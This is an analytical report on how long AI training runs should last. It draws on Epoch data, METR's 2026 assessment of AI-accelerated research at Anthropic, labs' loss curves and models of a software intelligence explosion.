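| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 100 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 89 | 34% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 90 | 34% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | July 2025 | 133 | 51% |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | December 2025 | 47 | 18% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | 33 | 13% |
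| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | 23 | 9% |
| SHARE-4B | April 2026 | 27 | 10% |

The last four are small by the standards of the biggest companies. Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 3 took about 260 times as much.

The length of a run depends partly on what you count. Olmo 3 took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Pretraining took 47 of those days, including time lost to crashes, and post-training took nine. After the release, the institute continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days, which brought the total to 77 days, 30 of them post-training. But the extra days used only 224 chips, while most of pretraining used 1,024, so they took about 11 percent as much chip time as pretraining. None of these figures includes developing the recipe, which the institute did on smaller models.

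The largest AI companies now say little about how long their training runs last. Epoch's list, which ends in July 2025, has no models from Anthropic. The latest language models on the list from OpenAI and Google are GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both from 2023.

Developers who publish detailed technical reports may also leave out how long training took. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of tokens, the batch sizes and the learning rates in its description of the training set-up, but not the number of days or chip-hours. The larger of the two models trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion parameters per token, so training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed per chip in the European Commission's H100 example, that is 5.5 million chip-hours. The run would have lasted 112 days on 2,048 such chips or 23 days on 10,000, and an outsider can't tell which is closer without knowing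 the size of the cluster.

A long run can use relatively little computation. Researchers trained SHARE-4B, a model for the humanities and social sciences, on eight Nvidia A100 chips that they had through an academic grant. EngGPT2 used 45 times as many chip-hours on the same kind of chip, but its developers had up to 512 chips and finished pretraining in four fewer days. GPT-NeoX-20B, which the open research group EleutherAI published in 2022, took 90 days to train. Grok 3 also took 90 days but used about 3,800 times as much computation.

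The two runs over the limit both trained game-playing systems, and both are weak counterexamples. Epoch lists OpenAI Five at 296 days, but that covers the whole project. Training took 180 days, and the engineers changed the system so often that the training recipe was never fixed. Epoch lists DreamerV3, from 2023, at 272 days and 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That averages 9.4 trillion FLOP per second, about a quarter of what one V100 chip delivers at 30 percent utilisation. A few more chips could have shortened the run, and the limit is meant for runs too large for that.

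### The 2023 test

Short runs do not show that developers reason as the calculation assumes. The post from the 2023 mentorship programme, which objected to how Epoch counted the cost of chips, also tested that assumption, starting with 746 training runs from Epoch's datasets. Most had no recorded length, and only 95 had all the information the test needed.

The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. This is shorter than three of the four limits the post tested (42.6, 10.0 and 9.1 months) but longer than the fourth, 5.4 months, which accounts for growing budgets as well as better hardware and algorithms. The run was almost certainly OpenAI Five, since the post dates it to 2019 and 4,320 hours is exactly 180 days. Falcon-180B later took 180 days too, so OpenAI Five is not the only run to exceed the 5.4-month limit. But that limit applies only to labs whose budgets grow while they wait.

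The post then looked for signs that developers were maximising computation per dollar. On average, their chips had been released 2.54 years earlier, and chips that old have about half the price-performance of the newest ones. In runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years. Developers who planned their start dates around better hardware would be expected to use it. However, some probably already had old chips or bought them at a discount, and the post's data would not show this because it generally used one price for each type of chip.

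Developers who start earlier should also have worse hardware, so among runs from the same year, the longer ones should have lower price-performance. The post found no such pattern in any year except 2016, for which it had only four runs. This is weak evidence against the effect, because at the 2022 rate of hardware progress, starting three months earlier lowers price-performance by only about 7 percent. Developers were using chips that differed in age by years, which would make such a small effect very hard to see.

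### A correlation that follows from the definition

The post found a strong correlation between the length of a run and its FLOP per dollar. Length explained 85 percent of the variation among runs of more than 100 hours, and 86 percent among runs above 10²⁰ FLOP. The post took this as a sign that developers were not maximising FLOP per dollar and could have raised it by training for longer.

Much of the correlation comes from how the post calculated the two quantities. It worked out the computation from the chips and the length of the run, assuming 30 percent utilisation throughout, and counted the full purchase price of the chips as the cost:

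FLOP per dollar = (chips × peak speed × 0.3 × run length) / (chips × price per chip)

The number of chips cancels, leaving:

FLOP per dollar = 0.3 × (peak speed / price per chip) × run length

Run length is therefore one of the factors in FLOP per dollar. It is the only factor that differs between two runs on the same type of chip, and most of the chips in the data were V100s or A100s. Run lengths also varied by several orders of magnitude, far more than price-performance did. Suppose lengths typically differ from the average by a factor of five and price-performance by a factor of two, and the two are uncorrelated. Length would then explain 84 percent of the variation in FLOP per dollar on a logarithmic scale, whatever the developers were trying to achieve. The post calls the correlation unsurprising.

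The inference about developers is still sound. A run shorter than the optimum could have done more computation per dollar by the same end date if it had started earlier. At the rates used to calculate the 8.6-month figure, a 90-day run achieves only 66 percent of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run with the same budget and end date.

The six runs above 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch's list all took between 89 and 104 days, little more than a third of the optimum. Labs reached the frontier with these short runs by using very large clusters. This is evidence against one of Sevilla and colleagues' arguments, that competition would favour labs whose runs are close to the optimal length, even if nobody had done the calculation.

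The post concluded with more than 95 percent confidence that the model does not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and with 85 percent confidence that it would not describe their future choices either. It still called the longer limits plausible. It suggested a rough limit of six months for runs before 2030, based on the data alone. Falcon-180B has come closest to exceeding that limit among the later runs on Epoch's list, at almost exactly six months.

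### Why labs stop sooner

The post's author also emailed AI researchers to ask how they decide how long a run should last. Many did not reply, and many who did said they could not reveal it. Members of EleutherAI said that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for anyone to plan runs around it, and that GPT-4 took longer to train because OpenAI changed hardware partway through.

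A commenter from Epoch on the same page accepts much of this, saying that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. But the commenter still finds the original argument convincing as an upper limit, and expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold if hardware and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have.

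A small change to the deadline calculation shows how the commercial trade-off could produce runs of a few months. Suppose a lab starts training today and wants its model to be as far ahead as possible of whatever its rivals have when it comes out. The lab's effective compute grows in proportion to the length of the run, L. Meanwhile, the effective compute of the best rival models grows at a rate r. The lab's position relative to its rivals is then proportional to:

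L × e^(−rL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/r. Here r includes the growth of rivals' budgets, because the best length depends on how strong their models will be. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computation used to train frontier models has grown 4.8x a year since 2020. If algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 14.4x a year. Then r is the natural log of 14.4, or 2.67, and the best length is 4.5 months.

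The frontier advances by about 25 percent a month. A lab three months into a run gains 33 percent from a fourth month, so it should continue. A lab five months in gains only 20 percent from a sixth, so it should already have stopped. A lab that loses customers while they wait for the new model should stop even sooner.

Smaller developers may run out of money. Arcee AI, a company of about 30 people, could pay for just over 30 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, and its pretraining run took 33 days. The whole effort produced four models in six months and cost $20 million. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports that the company had raised just under $50 million.

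Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues write in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that they prioritized stability in the model's design because they had so little time and compute. They also upgraded the run partway through. A newer version of the training software made training about 5 percent faster, and a new way of mixing documents worked so well in development that they used it for the last stage instead of saving it for the next model.

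Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that the previous generation of chips could also have trained Trinity Large, but would probably have taken two or three months, by which time newer models would have been out. Atkins was worried about being overtaken, as in the wait calculation, but at a run length far below 8.6 months. He was comparing Trinity Large with everything other labs would release in the meantime, including much better-funded models.

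A reader who commented on the report by Sevilla and colleagues suggested two further explanations. Developers have not yet settled on the best model designs, so they are reluctant to commit to one for long, and researchers want results they can publish. The second explanation is unrelated to the argument for the limit, but the first is close to it, since a developer who expects a better design soon is expecting algorithmic progress.

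Labs have many reasons to keep runs between one and four months, so it is impossible to tell from the lengths alone which reasons matter. Evidence against the limit would have to come from a run that lasted well over a year with one recipe and still produced a better model than a later start on the same budget could have. No known run has tested this. The calculation may still be right about such a run, even if it has had little influence on the run lengths labs choose.

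### Whether runs are still getting longer

The limit would matter more if runs kept getting longer. Epoch AI reports that run length has grown 1.2x a year across all notable models since 2010, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model. Run length has grown faster at the frontier, by 1.4x a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x), according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out.

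If that trend continues, frontier runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. Epoch estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a plausible trend and a plausible limit and calculating when the trend would reach the limit. The 90 percent interval is August 2025 to September 2029.

However, most of the growth seems to have come early in the period. On Epoch's list, GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, DeepMind's Gopher 38 days in 2021, Google's PaLM 64 days in 2022 and GPT-4 95 days in 2023. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, run length almost doubled each year. After that it stopped growing among the very largest runs:

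| Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

If run lengths had grown 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days, a run published in February 2025 would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as Grok 3's run. Six runs, some with estimated lengths, are too few to establish that growth has ended, but they make May 2027 look early for reaching the limit. If growth resumed at 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days, frontier runs would reach the limit in spring 2028, or around the end of 2030 at 1.2x.

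Extrapolating Epoch's trend gives a training time of about seven and a half months for a frontier model released in December 2026. No published training time confirms or contradicts this. The documented runs of 2026 took between 23 and 33 days, less than the 47 days for Olmo 3 in 2025, but the developers, chips and budgets were different. We can't infer training times at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from these runs, so we don't know whether frontier pretraining runs became longer or shorter in 2026.

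Post-training may be getting longer even if pretraining is not. When Arcee AI released a lightly post-trained version of Trinity Large in January 2026, it contrasted that light post-training with its peers' reinforcement learning runs, which "go on for months at a time". A trend in pretraining time would not capture such runs. Olmo 3's extra 21 days suggest that one reason for long runs is that a developer can keep a promising reinforcement learning run going on a fraction of its chips while using the rest for something else.

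### What happens to compute growth

Epoch AI estimated how much compute growth would slow if training runs stopped getting longer. It calculated how much computation the hardware behind each frontier model could have done in exactly one year, which removes the effect of longer runs. Measured this way, compute grows 3.2x a year instead of 4.8x. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about two years instead of 18 months, and compute would grow 33-fold in three years instead of 111-fold.

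The comparison is uncertain, because only 19 of the models had estimates of both compute and run length. It also assumes that runs keep getting longer until they last a year, then abruptly stop getting longer. Epoch acknowledges that this growth could slow much earlier, partly because competition encourages frequent releases.

Grok 3 shows that a lab can, at least once, make up for a constant run length by increasing computing power faster. xAI used about 17 times as much computation as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, in a run five days shorter. That is growth of 4.3x a year between the two releases. The whole industry can't do this indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier runs has been growing 2.4x a year, about as fast as the world's total stock of Nvidia chips, which has been growing 2.3x a year. To grow much faster than that, training runs would need an ever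 larger share of the total.

Bigger clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and completion. If OpenAI's computing stock kept growing at its current 2.2x a year, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Epoch says the delay applies mainly to a lab's total stock, and individual training runs could still grow faster.

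Labs can spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But the more chips work on one model, the more data they have to exchange. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes an estimate by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph of the scale at which this makes training inefficient. For runs of at most three months with present technology, the threshold is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, above which chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

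That is 57 times the size of Grok 3. If training runs grow 4.8x a year from Grok 3, they will reach that size in autumn 2027. At 3.2x a year, they will reach it in summer 2028. A lab could then do almost three times as much computation on the same cluster by training for 8.6 months instead of three. Labs have had little need for longer runs since GPT-4, but these would then be one of the few ways left to keep increasing the computation in a single run.

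## Recalculating when AI speeds up algorithm research

The estimates of 2x to 4x a year for pretraining methods describe a period when AI did little of the research. If AI now makes the research faster, methods improve more quickly and the optimal run becomes shorter. The simplest case is a single step up to a higher, steady rate. Progress that keeps accelerating needs a different calculation. (The run lengths in this section are this report's own, as are other calculations for which the text names no source.)

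### Optimal runs at a higher rate

With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, the growth rates are 1.10 and 0.30, and the optimal run lasts 8.6 months. If AI makes algorithmic progress s times as fast, it multiplies the first rate and leaves the second alone. In years:

optimal run = 1 / (1.10s + 0.30)

A speed-up of 2 gives 1 / 2.50, or 0.4 years, which is 4.8 months.

| Speed-up | Algorithmic progress per year | Optimal run | Optimal run without hardware progress | Result of an 8.6-month run |
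|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 8.6 months | 10.9 months | 100% |
| 2 times | 9x | 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 81% |
| 3 times | 27x | 3.3 months | 3.6 months | 53% |
| 5 times | 243x | 2.1 months | 2.2 months | 18% |
| 10 times | 59,000x | 1.1 months | 1.1 months | Under 1% |

A speed-up of 2 means that a year's progress takes six months. Methods then improve 3x in each half of the year, so the yearly factor is 9x, not 6x. The calculation requires the rate to hold only for about as long as the run, so the very large yearly factors in the lower rows don't have to last a full year. In every row, chips and methods together improve by a factor of e, about 2.7, over the length of the optimal run.

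The last column shows how much effective compute a developer loses by not noticing that algorithm research has sped up and continuing to plan 8.6-month runs. If the pace has doubled, the developer loses 19 percent of the possible effective compute, which a somewhat larger cluster could make up. If it has increased fivefold, the loss is more than four fifths.

Hardware progress soon matters little because its growth rate stays at 0.30 while the speed-up multiplies the growth rate of algorithms. Hardware makes up 21 percent of g without a speed-up, 8 percent at a speed-up of 3 and less than 3 percent at 10. Ignoring better chips lengthens the optimal run by more than two months without a speed-up, but by only about three days at a speed-up of 5.

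The choice between the earlier scenarios also matters less when AI speeds up algorithm research. Without a speed-up, the optimal run lasts 10.9 months for a lab with a fixed cluster and 4.9 months for one that gets better chips and a bigger budget by waiting. With a speed-up of 3, these fall to 3.6 and 2.6 months.

Runs of 90 days, which have been typical of the very largest models, would reach the limit at a speed-up of about 3.4.

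### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

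Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

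A sudden jump in capability can look like faster progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos models, with no change in the rate of progress otherwise. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There may still have been both a jump and a faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that it fitted well if progress was also 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. Only the change in rate matters to a developer planning the next run, because a jump that has already happened gives no reason to wait.

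The run-length formula requires an estimate of algorithmic progress. METR's staff saw Anthropic's own estimates, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, which it described as confidential information that could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to infer algorithmic progress from the capability scores.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That share affects how long the faster rate is likely to last, but it doesn't directly affect the optimal run length, because a developer who waits gets the same improved methods whether people or AI invented them.

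### From faster capabilities to faster algorithms

If capability progress has doubled in speed, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the methods must account for all of it, even though they were previously only one of the two sources of growth. Cotra estimates that efficiency gains now come 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

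The arithmetic is simple if capability scores rise by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute, as the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes. Let c be the growth rate of training compute, a the old growth rate of efficiency and a′ the new one. Growth rates add, so if the total has doubled while c has stayed the same:

a′ + c = 2(a + c)

a′/a = 2 + c/a

How much efficiency gains speed up depends on how fast training compute was growing before, relative to efficiency. If compute grew half as fast as efficiency, efficiency gains now come 2.5 times as fast as before. If the two grew equally fast, efficiency gains now come 3 times as fast.

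If frontier training compute grows 4.8x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithmic progress is 3x, the factor would be 3.4. But Anthropic may have relied less on compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. That is less than a third of what xAI used for Grok 3, which came out in early 2025. If compute contributed little to Anthropic's progress in both periods, the factor is only slightly above 2. Cotra's range lies between these two cases.

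Cotra also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. To make progress 2 to 3 times as fast without more compute, AI would have to speed up labour by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

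The run-length formula uses the speed-up in how fast methods improve, not the speed-up in researchers' work. Putting Cotra's researcher speed-up of 10 into the table would give an optimal run of 1.1 months instead of 3.3. Cotra's model also implies that a speed-up is hard to sustain, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate.

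### What the loss curves show

Capability scores reflect both pretraining and everything that comes after it. Pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), a base model's error in predicting text, measures only the effect of pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports this loss for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code.

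Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which gives the figure of seven times. Nine months at the new rate lower it about as much as five years at the old one. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR now gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

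It would be a mistake to multiply the usual 3x a year by 7, which would give an optimal run of a month and a half, because the sevenfold speed-up is relative to a period when OpenAI's base models were barely improving. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that they changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models. Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so the faster decline is not all due to better methods.

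The measurement is also open to doubt, because OpenAI's test data are limited and the company changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts that it is. The change in how text is divided came long before February 2026, so it could distort the slow part of the curve but not produce the break by itself.

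Anthropic followed in December, when Kaplan published the company's loss curve. The curve starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model's loss is sharply lower and that its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, since Anthropic had not stagnated, its smaller change is what one would expect if OpenAI's sevenfold figure exaggerates the underlying speed-up.

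Broad measures of capability show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR researchers. Test scores also depend on how well a model uses a long series of output tokens to work through a problem, and that skill can improve while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have gotten most of its progress from that skill before 2026 and more of it from pretraining since, so the overall rate of progress could have stayed steady while pretraining sped up.

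### Delayed research and reinforcement learning

A faster decline in loss does not prove that research has sped up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's break came mostly from applying older research all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then said that two years of research had come to fruition together in a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods that had accumulated, and used computing power it could not exploit before.

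A backlog of that size could be enough to explain METR's figure. Suppose methods always improve at the same rate, but two years' worth of progress from 2022 through 2025 did not reach OpenAI's models until after February 2026. The models would have gained two years of progress in the four years before the break and 2.75 years in the nine months after it. The second rate is about seven times the first, even though research never sped up. The close match with METR's figure is partly luck, since the inputs are round numbers and the example ignores changes in training compute.

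Working through a backlog of ideas gives a one-time improvement, so it would not shorten future runs. Once OpenAI has used up the old ideas, methods would go back to improving at the usual rate, and the optimal run length would return to 8.6 months. But this explanation fits Anthropic less well. Its models' loss never levelled off in the same way, so Anthropic had less of a backlog to release, yet its pretraining progress also seems to have sped up.

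Another explanation for the faster rise in Anthropic's capability scores comes from the blogger nostalgebraist. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) suggests that Anthropic is getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speedup, it would be odd for it to look so much like OpenAI's, which happened before agents were good enough to help.

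Epoch AI's data support the first part of this. The best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, which was above the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is only one data point on whether AI is speeding up research.

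Under this explanation, the faster rate could last, but it would come from post-training and so have little effect on the optimal length of a pretraining run. METR partly agrees, saying that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It quotes one Anthropic researcher who also favours a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the cause. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are also redacted, so outsiders cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's argument. The loss curves are some evidence against that argument, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and cannot explain why Anthropic's base models also improved faster.

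### The limit at Anthropic's rate of progress

If the usual efficiency growth of 3x a year speeds up by Cotra's factor of 2.5 to 3, the optimal run lasts 3.3 to 3.9 months. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other figures, again assuming that training compute had been growing between half as fast and just as fast as efficiency.

| Speed-up in capability | Speed-up in algorithms | Optimal run |
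|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 5.8 to 6.3 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 5.3 to 5.8 months |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 2.5 to 3 times | 3.3 to 3.9 months |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 4 to 5 times | 2.1 to 2.6 months |

According to gw, outside estimates of the length of the largest current runs are usually three to four months, so the main estimate puts the limit almost exactly at their current length. Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP already took about three months in 2023, so this match doesn't mean that labs have shortened their runs in response to faster progress. If the estimate is right, labs no longer have the wide margin below the limit that they used to have, and making runs longer would no longer be a sensible way to get more computation.

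However, 3.3 to 3.9 months may be too short, because Cotra's factor covers every improvement that raises capability, including those that need no new pretraining run. A lab does not have to delay pretraining to benefit from a method it can apply afterwards. The gains from such methods can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the increase came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

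If half of the faster growth rate comes from methods of that kind, the optimal pretraining run lasts 6.2 to 7.2 months. If pretraining methods have not sped up at all, it is still 8.6 months. The loss data make that unlikely at OpenAI and less likely at Anthropic, but they don't show how long the faster rate will continue.

A developer can plan a run without knowing how much AI will speed up algorithm research. A run of 5.2 months achieves 90 percent of the best possible result whether algorithms keep improving at the old rate or improve three times as fast. A three-month run achieves 67 percent at the old rate and almost 100 percent at the faster one.

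The shorter limits apply only to developers who would gain access to better methods by waiting. Anthropic keeps many of its discoveries secret, so a speed-up inside Anthropic may do little for a university or a small company. Their limits depend on how quickly better methods become available to them through publications, open models or their own research. If that rate is still 3x a year, the limit is still 8.6 months, although the finished model may be much worse than Anthropic's models at that point.

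### Delays between training and release

A lab cannot release a model on the day pretraining ends. It still has to do the post-training and test the result. Suppose these steps take a fixed time D and the lab has to release the model at T. Pretraining then has to end at T − D. With H for price-performance and A for the efficiency of pretraining methods, both as of the start date S:

effective compute per dollar = H(S) × A(S) × (T − D − S)

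The delay means pretraining must end D earlier, but it does not change the trade-off before that deadline. The expression is still largest when the run lasts 1/g, so the lab should keep the same L and start D earlier. At release, the pretraining recipe is L + D old.

The cost of the delay depends heavily on the rate of progress. Starting earlier by D multiplies effective compute by e^(−gD). For a delay of two months:

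| Speed-up | Optimal run | Age of the recipe at release | Effective compute lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months | 10.6 months | 21% |
| 2 times | 4.8 months | 6.8 months | 34% |
| 3 times | 3.3 months | 5.3 months | 45% |
| 5 times | 2.1 months | 4.1 months | 62% |
| 10 times | 1.1 months | 3.1 months | 85% |

At a speed-up of 3, cutting the delay from two months to one would give the lab 35 percent more effective compute at release. That is more than it could gain by correcting a run that was 50 percent shorter or longer than optimal. Faster progress therefore gives labs a stronger incentive to shorten testing. The incentive is weaker if rivals test for just as long, because a shared delay does not change who is ahead.

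Real delays can be longer than two months. 机器之心 reports that the internal Anthropic model from August 2026 was still unreleased in early December. However, Anthropic may never have meant to release it.

The lab can use the cluster to pretrain its next model during the tests. With a two-month delay, runs become shorter than the delay at a speed-up of a little over 5, so the lab would finish pretraining its next model before releasing the last one. At a speed-up of 10, one newer base model would be ready by the release date and another would be a few days from completion. The lab could test them all in parallel or release only every second or third model.

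Delays also make a speed-up hard to see from outside. A pretraining improvement that arrives just as a run begins can't be used until the next run, and the public sees it only when that model is released. dprkay guesses that pretraining improvements take three to six months longer to show up than post-training improvements. A developer who estimates g from the latest released models is therefore measuring methods that are several months old, and will plan runs that are too long if progress has sped up since.

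## Run lengths in a software intelligence explosion

The shorter runs calculated for Anthropic's rate of progress assume that AI speeds up algorithm research once and that the new pace then stays steady. But faster research also produces better AI, and if that AI does the research, the pace may keep rising. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when it happens without additional hardware. Training time could hold it back, because many new methods help research only after a lab has trained a model with them. (Calculations in this section for which the text names no source are this report's own.)

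### The feedback loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model. AI researchers run on a fixed set of chips and write one paper a month each. After a certain number of papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling takes more papers than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. The table compares a case where the number of papers needed triples with each doubling to one where it grows by half.

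| AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (growing by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the one before, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down. If it needs only 1.5 times as many, each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take less than eight months, however many there are, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, progress would hit a limit before that.

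In this toy model, discoveries take effect at once, but in practice large pretraining runs take months. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, research has to wait while the successor trains.

Eth and Davidson reply that a lab can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. Suppose training takes two months and methods then become 30 times as efficient. The lab could shorten the run to 20 days and still give the new model ten times the effective compute of the old one. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

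### How quickly progress accelerates

The doublings parameter N is how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A low N means fast acceleration. In the accelerating case above, N is about 2.4.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a standard economic model of research, in which the growth rate of software depends on how much AI labour is available and how far software has already advanced. With E for AI labour and A for the efficiency of software:

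growth rate of A ∝ E^p × A^(−p/r)

The parameter p measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. At the median estimate of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.23 times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way and need computing power for experiments. The parameter r is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is low, new improvements quickly become hard to find.

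If new methods take effect at once, AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so E can be replaced by A. Each doubling of software then doubles the pace p × (1 − 1/r) times, and N is the reciprocal:

N = 1 / (p × (1 − 1/r))

With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, N is 5.6, which Davidson and Houlden round to 5.

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and they give this a probability of about 60 percent. The value of 2.5 is close to their median for those cases alone, so an N of 5 is an estimate for a world in which an explosion does happen. Their median for all cases is 1.2, which gives an N of 20, and software would then have to become about a million times as efficient before the pace of progress doubled.

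The evidence for any of these values is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) warns that r could be half as high, perhaps low enough to prevent an explosion, if much of past progress came from methods that depend on growing training runs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead bases its model on how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions and interpreting experiments. In its simulations, superintelligence can follow the first fully automated AI research within months, but sometimes the explosion fizzles out and further progress requires more computing power.

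### One extra doubling for faster training

Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), examines the retraining objection. The note's theoretical argument divides AI development into two steps, improving the software and training a model with it. For AI progress to become twice as fast, both steps have to take half as long.

Halving the time for software research takes N doublings of software efficiency. With one more doubling, the lab can also halve the training time by training an equally capable model with half as much computation. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed from N to N + 1.

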